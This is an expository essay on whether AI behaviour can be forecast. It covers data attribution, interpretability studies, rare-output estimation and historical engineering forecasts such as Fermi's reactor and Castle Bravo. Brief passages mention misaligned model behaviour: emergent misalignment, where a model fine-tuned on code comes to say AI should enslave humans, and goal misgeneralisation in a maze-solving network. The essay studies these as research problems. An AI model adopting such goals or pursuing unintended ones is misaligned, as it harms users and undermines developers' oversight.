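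We can test the estimate on the one-parameter network that multiplies its input by θ. Its three training examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 1 with the targets 3, 6 and 5, and its loss is half the squared error. The best θ is 20/6, or 3.33, so the network outputs 33.3 for the input 10. For the third example, g is −1.67 and H is 6, so the formula predicts that removing the example will lower θ by 0.28 and change the output to 30.6. Retraining without it gives exactly 30. The predicted change is close but too small, because the formula doesn't account for the change in curvature when an example is removed.

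In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset, then fitted a simple formula that gives every training image a weight for each test image. Adding up the weights of the images in a new subset predicts how confidently a classifier trained on that subset will label the test image. The formula predicted well for subsets they had not used to fit it, which is surprising given how complicated training is. But fitting it takes too many training runs to be practical for a large language model.

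Researchers usually score the methods that need less computation by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means that the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In large networks, most methods' predictions have correlated only weakly with the actual outputs. In 2025 Ilyas and Logan Engstrom calculated the effect of each example through every step of the training run, and reported correlations above 0.9 when they removed a small share of the data. Their method needs a complete record of the run and a lot of computation for each output, and it gets less accurate as the share removed grows.

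Estimates for models of commercial scale are rougher. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training passages influenced the output of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an idea with the output, while in smaller models they often shared only words. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases. Nobody could check these estimates by retraining such a model thousands of times, so their accuracy is much less certain than in the small experiments.

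Before a fine-tuning run, a developer could use attribution to forecast how a proposed dataset would change the probability of a particular bad answer. But to catch emergent misalignment this way, someone checking a set of programming exercises would have had to think of asking whether training on them would make the model more likely to say that AI should enslave humans.

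## Predicting behaviour from the mechanism found inside the network

Someone who knew the algorithm a network runs could work out its answer to any input, including inputs nobody had tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such algorithms from trained parameters. Their clearest successes are with small networks on artificial tasks, where they can check a proposed mechanism against the right answers. On slightly harder tasks, good predictions have led people to credit networks with mechanisms they didn't have, and at least once a network's mistakes have hidden a real mechanism.

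### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind modern language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

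From the trained parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c the score

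cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder, because a difference of 113 is a whole number of turns. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

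The wave patterns could have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation to test whether the network relied on them. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything else cut it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten internal directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that treats all 113 answers as equally likely.

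The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores the network gives to all possible answers, right and wrong, which makes it a far more detailed prediction than an accuracy figure. But running the network on all 12,769 pairs takes almost no time, so nobody needed the formula to find out what the network would do.

The account let Nanda and colleagues detect a change that ordinary testing missed. They went back through the training run and measured how well the network would have done using only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped. However, they took the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

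An explanation of how one network works may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different ways of doing the same sums. An unsuitable analysis can also make a network look more complicated than it is. Researchers who analysed networks trained on modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes to the use of waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, the pattern becomes simple, because the network replaces each number with its logarithm and adds the logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1.

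### Turning an explanation into a proof

Marcus Arvan objected to interpretability because people who look inside a network also generalise from limited observations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answer this objection for one simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they use their explanation of the network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input.

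Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Each model gives larger numbers more weight, then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 7, 40, 12, 41, the number 41 gets about 77 per cent of the weight.

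Proofs can use different amounts of this explanation. The simplest proof uses none of it and runs the model on every sequence. A shorter proof uses the fact that, in this network design, correct answers on simple sequences guarantee correct answers on more complicated ones. If a model answers 63 for (5, 5, 63, 40), (20, 20, 63, 40) and a few similar sequences, it must also answer 63 for (5, 20, 63, 40). The shortest proofs also use the account of how the weights depend on size.

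| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The models are no less accurate in the last row than in the first, but the proof in the last row cannot rule out errors on 65 per cent of sequences. Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of similar length that relied on a simplified description of the weights. The guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the description fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to grade explanations that researchers have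 reached by other means.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that small errors accumulate. If a hundred parts of a network each deviate from the explanation by 0.1 in a random direction, the total deviation is typically about 1. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In one of Gross and colleagues' attempts, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out.

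In principle, a proof can also cover the untested conditions that worried Arvan, if someone can specify the inputs exactly. The proof still needs an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for "the largest number" but not for honesty.

### Street routes without a consistent map

In the examples so far, researchers found the mechanism before relying on it. People more often infer a mechanism from good performance, which is risky. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, though it keeps no record of the board.

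Their main study used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on lists of turns, each list preceded by the start and destination, and asked whether the networks had learned the street map. The usual tests suggested they had. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a probe (a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity) identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

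Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes, with the same destination, have the same legal continuations, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same ones for both. They also forced some taxis to take random detours and measured how often the network still produced a valid route.

| Journeys used in training | Same-place test (perfect map = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
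|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wandering, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random slips could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

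### The map that was there after all

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To check whether the network used this information, they edited its record of the taxi's position, replacing one intersection with another nearby. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn was usually correct for the new position. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Disabling it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

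The failures occurred because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This is usually harmless, because the patterns that overlap most belong to intersections with the same legal turns. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the positions in a test with longer journeys.

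The two diagnoses predict different mistakes. If the network has a false map, its errors should recur at particular streets on journeys of any length. If it loses track of its position, errors should occur mostly on long journeys, far from the destination, and strengthening the position signal should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened this signal and raised the share of journeys with only legal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success in a severe detour test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so the second diagnosis doesn't yet explain all the failures.

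Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues also compared the large wandering network with a smaller one trained on the same kind of journeys. The two networks' internal maps were about equally accurate, but the smaller network completed 77.5 per cent of the detour tests. A forecaster who knew only the quality of the maps would not have predicted the difference in their detour results.

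### Orbits without Newton's law

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. That accuracy doesn't show that the network learned Newton's law, because Kepler's older description of orbits as ellipses, which doesn't mention forces, implies the same orbits.

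To distinguish the possibilities, Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already represented the masses and distances should learn this easily. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The search itself was sound, because it recovered the correct law every time from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

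They found something similar in networks trained on Othello. After extra training to reproduce the board, a network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often the same as those on the real one. The networks seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed to choose a legal move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on ordinary coordinates from a simpler set of orbits, and added noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

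| Past positions available | Variation in force that a probe recovers | Variation in the ellipse's shape that a probe recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network given 100 positions in effect fitted an ellipse, while the one given two calculated forces. The ellipse-fitter made smaller errors on these orbits, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the network that had not learned Newton's law. The two networks' predictions should differ if, for example, a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the forces would predict accurately in situations so unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

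### The maze network

The maze-solving network that Alex Turner and colleagues studied is more relevant to the disputes about AI goals, because it is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation (a trained system competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend). It trained in mazes with cheese in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes still went to the corner. Turner and colleagues collected other people's predictions before the analysis, which guards against hindsight bias.

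*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) separated the two attractions. It recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network ignore the cheese. The paper made a similar vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right square, and adding it strengthened the pull towards that corner.

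If the vector records where the cheese is, and not the layout of the walls, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place. It did, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So the researchers could predict which change would make the network ignore the cheese in a maze they had not analysed. They could influence two of the things that attract the network, but this is much less than a full account of how it chooses a path.

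### Behaviours too rare to test for

Even a good account of a mechanism may leave out the rare case that matters, and passing every ordinary test is little evidence about that case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an output never appears in testing, the count of zero can't show whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), extrapolate from the test questions that come closest to producing the behaviour. Testers calculate the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer to each of many questions. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, to estimate the highest probability they would find among many more questions.

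Suppose the bad answer has a probability above 10⁻⁸ on one test question in 10, above 10⁻⁶ on one in 100, and above 10⁻⁴ on one in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the probability will exceed 1 per cent on one question in 10,000. Testers who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 questions would very probably see nothing wrong. But a million questions from users would include about 100 with a probability above 1 per cent, and those alone would make at least one bad answer more likely than not.

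The forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on the test questions resembling those that users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the questions from earlier use or a small trial release, but this would not help if people started using the model for something new. They also list checking the fit of the curve and adding uncertainty estimates as future improvements. Without those estimates, a developer can't tell whether a forecast of one incident a month is consistent with one a day.

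*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method first finds inputs for which the model gives the target word a moderately high score, then estimates what share of similar inputs would pass a higher threshold, and repeats this until the word is the model's first choice. If one input in 100 passes at each of four stages, the overall probability is 10⁻⁸, and a few thousand samples per stage can be enough to estimate it. The paper also proposes a scoring rule for such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste auditors' time.

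### Estimating outputs from the weights

All these methods run the model on inputs. Another approach calculates the average output from the parameters. For example, a simple artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. Averaging 10,000 runs of the neuron would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.006.

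*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this kind of calculation through every layer of a network. At each layer it tracks a summary of the distribution, such as the average and the spread, instead of individual inputs. For very wide networks with random parameters, the paper reports more accurate estimates than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that calculation can match any other method of estimation for trained networks too, provided the calculation also uses knowledge of how training arrived at the parameters. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The paper calls this conjecture bold. Random networks are weak evidence for it because they lack the structure that training produces, and that structure determines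 whether a network will do something dangerous.

### How far this reaches for frontier models

As of 2026, nobody can use these methods to derive a frontier model's behaviour in a new situation from its parameters. The extreme-value method comes closest to practical use because it needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. However, it treats the mechanism as unknown and covers only behaviours that somebody has specified.

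The size of frontier models is one obstacle. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis of a single layer took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Size may not be the hardest problem, though, since Beckmann and colleagues found the map of Manhattan in a network with about 1.5 billion parameters.

They could find it because they already had a map of Manhattan to compare it with. In every study above, researchers knew the correct sum, the largest number, the streets, the law of gravity or the position of the cheese before they looked inside the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone has decided to look for. Nobody has a comparable reference for the goals a general-purpose assistant might develop, so researchers must guess what those goals are before they can look for them.

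## Technologies forecast from theory before they were built

Physicists and engineers had to forecast the behaviour of unbuilt machines long before anyone tried to forecast AI. In the cases below, they had a theory and some measurements on smaller or simpler systems, but they could test the full-scale machine only by building it. Comparing the successes with the failures suggests when people can trust a theory beyond the range of its tests. These are famous cases, so they can't show how often such forecasts come true. Measuring that would take statistical records.

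### The critical size of the first reactor

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. They called it a pile, because it was a large stack of graphite with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Some neutrons escape through the surface, but a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. The team needed to know the critical size, at which each neutron leads on average to exactly one more and the reaction sustains itself.

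Theory supplied an equation. Argonne National Laboratory recounts how the physicist Arthur Compton watched Fermi work it out at a blackboard. For a spherical pile it amounts to

R = π √(M²/(k − 1)),

where R is the critical radius and M² measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. The reproduction factor k is the number of new neutrons that each neutron would produce in an infinitely large pile. If k is 1 or less, no pile will work, whatever its size. The value of k depends heavily on the purity of the graphite and uranium, so the team had to measure it.

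They did this on piles too small to sustain a reaction. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the results as 1.067 for lumps of uranium metal and 1.039 for uranium oxide. Its figures imply an M² of about 660 square centimetres, and so a critical radius of 3.1 metres for metal and 4.1 metres for oxide. The team had only about six tons of metal, so they filled most of the pile with oxide. For the mixture they used, the small-pile measurements imply an effective radius of 3.67 metres. The finished pile's effective radius was 3.55 metres, about 3 per cent less.

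If k had been slightly lower, at 1.01, the radius would have been about 8 metres and the pile would have needed ten times as much material. The team built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile failed to reach criticality. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile reached its critical size before they had completed the planned sphere.

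Fermi's team knew when to stop building the pile because they measured the neutrons as they built. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9 others, one starting neutron produces a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the average is 0.99, the total is 100. The count therefore rises without limit as the pile approaches criticality, and its reciprocal falls to zero. The count also rises with the square of the pile's radius for a reason unrelated to criticality, so Fermi divided the square of the radius by the count.

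| Layers of the pile | Neutron count per minute at the centre | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49. A line through the readings at layers 36 and 47 reaches zero at layer 53, and a line through the last two readings reaches it at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical size. The early estimates were too low, which was safe because anyone who believed them would have become cautious too soon. The team stacked 57 layers, and with nothing inserted in the pile to absorb the extra neutrons, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 others.

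During the later stages the builders kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in slots in the pile, and removed them once a day to take a reading. Any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. Even with every strip out, the intensity took about a minute to double, because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge late. The builders therefore never had to rely on the theory to predict much beyond the next layer.

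### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Physicists could not test this in stages. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller's colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in his calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later wrote a report on the problem, which remained classified until 1973. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* dates the report to 1946, the year after the first bomb test, but explains that earlier calculations had already reassured the physicists.

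The report compares how fast newly heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, since a reaction can spread only if the gain is faster. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. The physicists could calculate this loss from established theory. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a reaction at every collision, following their stated policy of making the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain.

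They calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. It stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell to about 1.6 at the most extreme. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures. In a large enough volume of hot air, the escaping light would take further energy from the electrons.

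The margin of 1.6 was calculated from deliberately pessimistic inputs. It would be alarming if they were best guesses, since an error of a factor of two could remove it. If nitrogen nuclei fuse in only one collision out of ten, the true safety factor is 16. In experiments, reactions between nitrogen and some lighter particles were at most about a sixteenth as likely as the report assumed for nitrogen with nitrogen. This evidence was only indirect, and the report recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

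No nuclear explosion has ignited the air, which agrees with the forecast. But this is a weak test of the calculation, because the air would not ignite whether the true safety factor was 1.6 or 1,000.

### Castle Bravo

In 1954, eight years after the report, physicists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb they had designed. The bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, used a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as five to six. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

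The usual explanation is that the designers left out a nuclear reaction. Their fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Lithium-6 was known to absorb a neutron and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the more common lithium-7 as inert, although a fast neutron can split it into helium, tritium and a slower neutron that can react again.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, though they can see why people believed it. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the chance of one form of the lithium-7 reaction at 50 millibarns, a unit that measures how large a target the nucleus presents. By July another Los Alamos report had put it at 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. But when Los Alamos physicists simulated the bomb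 with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A physicist at the rival laboratory in Livermore ran an independent check and got similar results.

The published paper gives the conclusion without the simulations, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the fault lay elsewhere in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials respond to extreme pressure and heat. They say nobody may ever fully understand the real reason. This is a severe form of Duhem's problem, because the explosion tested every assumption at once. For decades people accepted a plausible explanation, based on a real error in the data, without checking whether that error was large enough to account for the result.

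### How the Wright brothers found their error

Wilbur and Orville Wright also started with a failed prediction, but they could test its parts separately. They had designed their gliders with the standard formula of the time, which Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* gives as

L = C × K × S × V².

L is the lift, S is the wing area and V is the speed of the air. C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's angle and shape. The Wrights took it from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. K is the pressure of air on a flat plate facing the wind. For about 150 years, engineers had accepted a value of 0.005, named after John Smeaton. NASA reports that the brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

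The error could be in C or in K, and the brothers' first test wrongly suggested that it was in C. Wright (1901) described the test in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a fellow aviation pioneer. The brothers mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the wind pushed them in opposite directions. The plate had two-thirds of the wing's area, so the two should balance when C was about two-thirds. Both surfaces were in the same wind, so K cancelled out and the test checked only Lilienthal's table. According to the table, they should have balanced at 5 degrees, but they balanced at 18, so the table seemed badly wrong.

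Ten days later Wright discussed Chanute's remark that Smeaton's coefficient of 0.005 came from experiments in natural wind, while experiments in still air had given about 0.003. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings at 45 angles each. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had found to their surprise that Lilienthal's table was largely correct and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. Its true value was about 0.0033.

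Correcting K reduces the predicted lift to two-thirds of the original figure, but the glider had produced only one-third. The remaining factor of two probably came from using Lilienthal's table for wings shaped differently from his. The tunnel tests fixed this too, because the brothers could measure the lift coefficient of each shape they might build. Their 1902 glider, designed with the new figures, had much better lift.

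The form of the lift equation was correct. Lift is proportional to the wing's area and the square of the airspeed, so the Wrights could measure coefficients on models a few inches long and use them for a glider that carried a man. Fermi's equation likewise allowed measurements on small piles to be used for a larger one. In both cases, the theory could predict results at a larger scale only after somebody had measured the right constants.

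### When the theory itself may be wrong

An error like the Bravo designers' matters most when the forecast is of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific report can give only the probability of a disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

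Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. About 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the calculated risk smaller would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such claims, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

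The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody in his day knew of radioactive heating. The loss of a Mars probe in 1999, when two teams' software used different units, was an error of calculation. Their example of an error of model is Castle Bravo, based on the lithium-7 explanation of its yield, which Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Bravo still shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of two even when they know the stakes are high, but it is no longer clear which kind of error they made.

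A safety analysis of an American particle collider put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions of the same kind, and people could only have observed this from a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

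Some critics object that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues answer that a reported risk close to zero has almost no room to be lower. They also allow for flaws in their own argument. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million.

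The result depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only about two in a billion. A mistyped number can invalidate a safety report without making the catastrophe likely. Ord and colleagues admit that the risk given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate. They say that giving several independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the other term, the chance that the argument is flawed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing independently, both fail one time in a million, and the example's added risk drops from one in a million to one in a billion.

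The same formula reduces forecasts that are close to certainty. A theoretical argument might put the probability of a disaster at 99.9 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability would then be 10 per cent, the overall probability is 82 per cent. A small chance of error makes little difference to moderate forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that neither case offers large statistical trials, so decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates. The thousandfold correction therefore has no direct use in most of the AI debate, though it would matter if a developer claimed to have proved that a system's risk was one in a billion.

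### Exploratory engineering

Forecasts of what a future technology could do raise a different problem, because the tools to build it may not exist. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of molecular machines, proposed exploratory engineering as a method for such cases. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that an ordinary engineering design leads to a product, while an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the aim as finding lower bounds on future abilities.

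Drexler's model was the early theory of space flight. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but physicists understood how one would move. The rocket equation is

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after burning its fuel. Suppose that reaching orbit takes a gain of 9 kilometres per second and the exhaust leaves at 3. Then the rocket must start with e³, or about 20, times its final mass. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. The calculation could not tell anyone what a real rocket would look like or when somebody would build it.

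In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to machines that would build products by joining molecules in exact positions. Nanotechnology Now presents the approach as a bridge between science and engineering, since engineers rely only on the most dependable scientific theories. Critics doubt that the theories are dependable enough. In a 2003 exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, the chemist Richard Smalley disputed that machines could control chemical reactions mechanically as Drexler proposed. Rocket designers could treat a rocket as a mass with an exhaust, but a molecular assembler would depend on the details of many chemical reactions, most of which nobody had tried.

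Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, accepts part of Drexler's claim for a different reason. Living cells already make molecules with great precision and convert energy at the nanoscale, so some form of nanotechnology must be possible. But cells work on different principles from Drexler's scaled-down machinery, so their existence doesn't show that his designs would work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether anyone could develop such manufacturing, how they would do it, or when. Drexler's claim sets a lower bound on what is possible without saying when it will be built, so the absence of assemblers today does not refute it. Critics can instead test the particular reactions that his designs need.

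### Which conditions hold for learning machines

These forecasts seem to have been more reliable when someone had already tested the laws governing the machine's parts, when builders could measure a quantity as it approached a threshold, or when the claim was about a bound rather than a particular design.

| Forecast | Tested laws for the parts | Quantity approaching a threshold | Kind of claim | Result |
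|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor | Yes, from small piles | Yes, the neutron count | Size of one design | Within about 3% |
| Ignition of the air | For energy losses, but not nitrogen fusion | No | Bound on every explosion considered | No ignition |
| Castle Bravo | Only in part | No | Yield of one design | More than twice the forecast |
| 1901 glider | No, a constant was wrong | No | Lift of one design | A third of the forecast |
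| Molecular assemblers | Disputed | No | Lower bound on future ability | Still open |

No forecast in the table met all three conditions. The reactor forecast succeeded without being a bound, and the forecast about the air succeeded without a threshold that anyone could approach safely. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is a clear reason for each condition, so it's worth asking whether AI forecasters can meet them.

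AI researchers have tested laws for some quantities, such as a larger model's loss and the best learning rate for training it. Fermi's measurement of k, the neutron multiplication factor, still applied to a large pile because the pile repeated the same small arrangement of uranium and graphite. But a large language model does not consist of many copies of a small one, and training can give it internal mechanisms that the small model lacks. Widely accepted constants can also be wrong, as were the air-pressure coefficient of 0.005 that the Wrights used and the scaling-law constants that Epoch AI had to correct. Nobody has any constants to measure yet for a model's goals.

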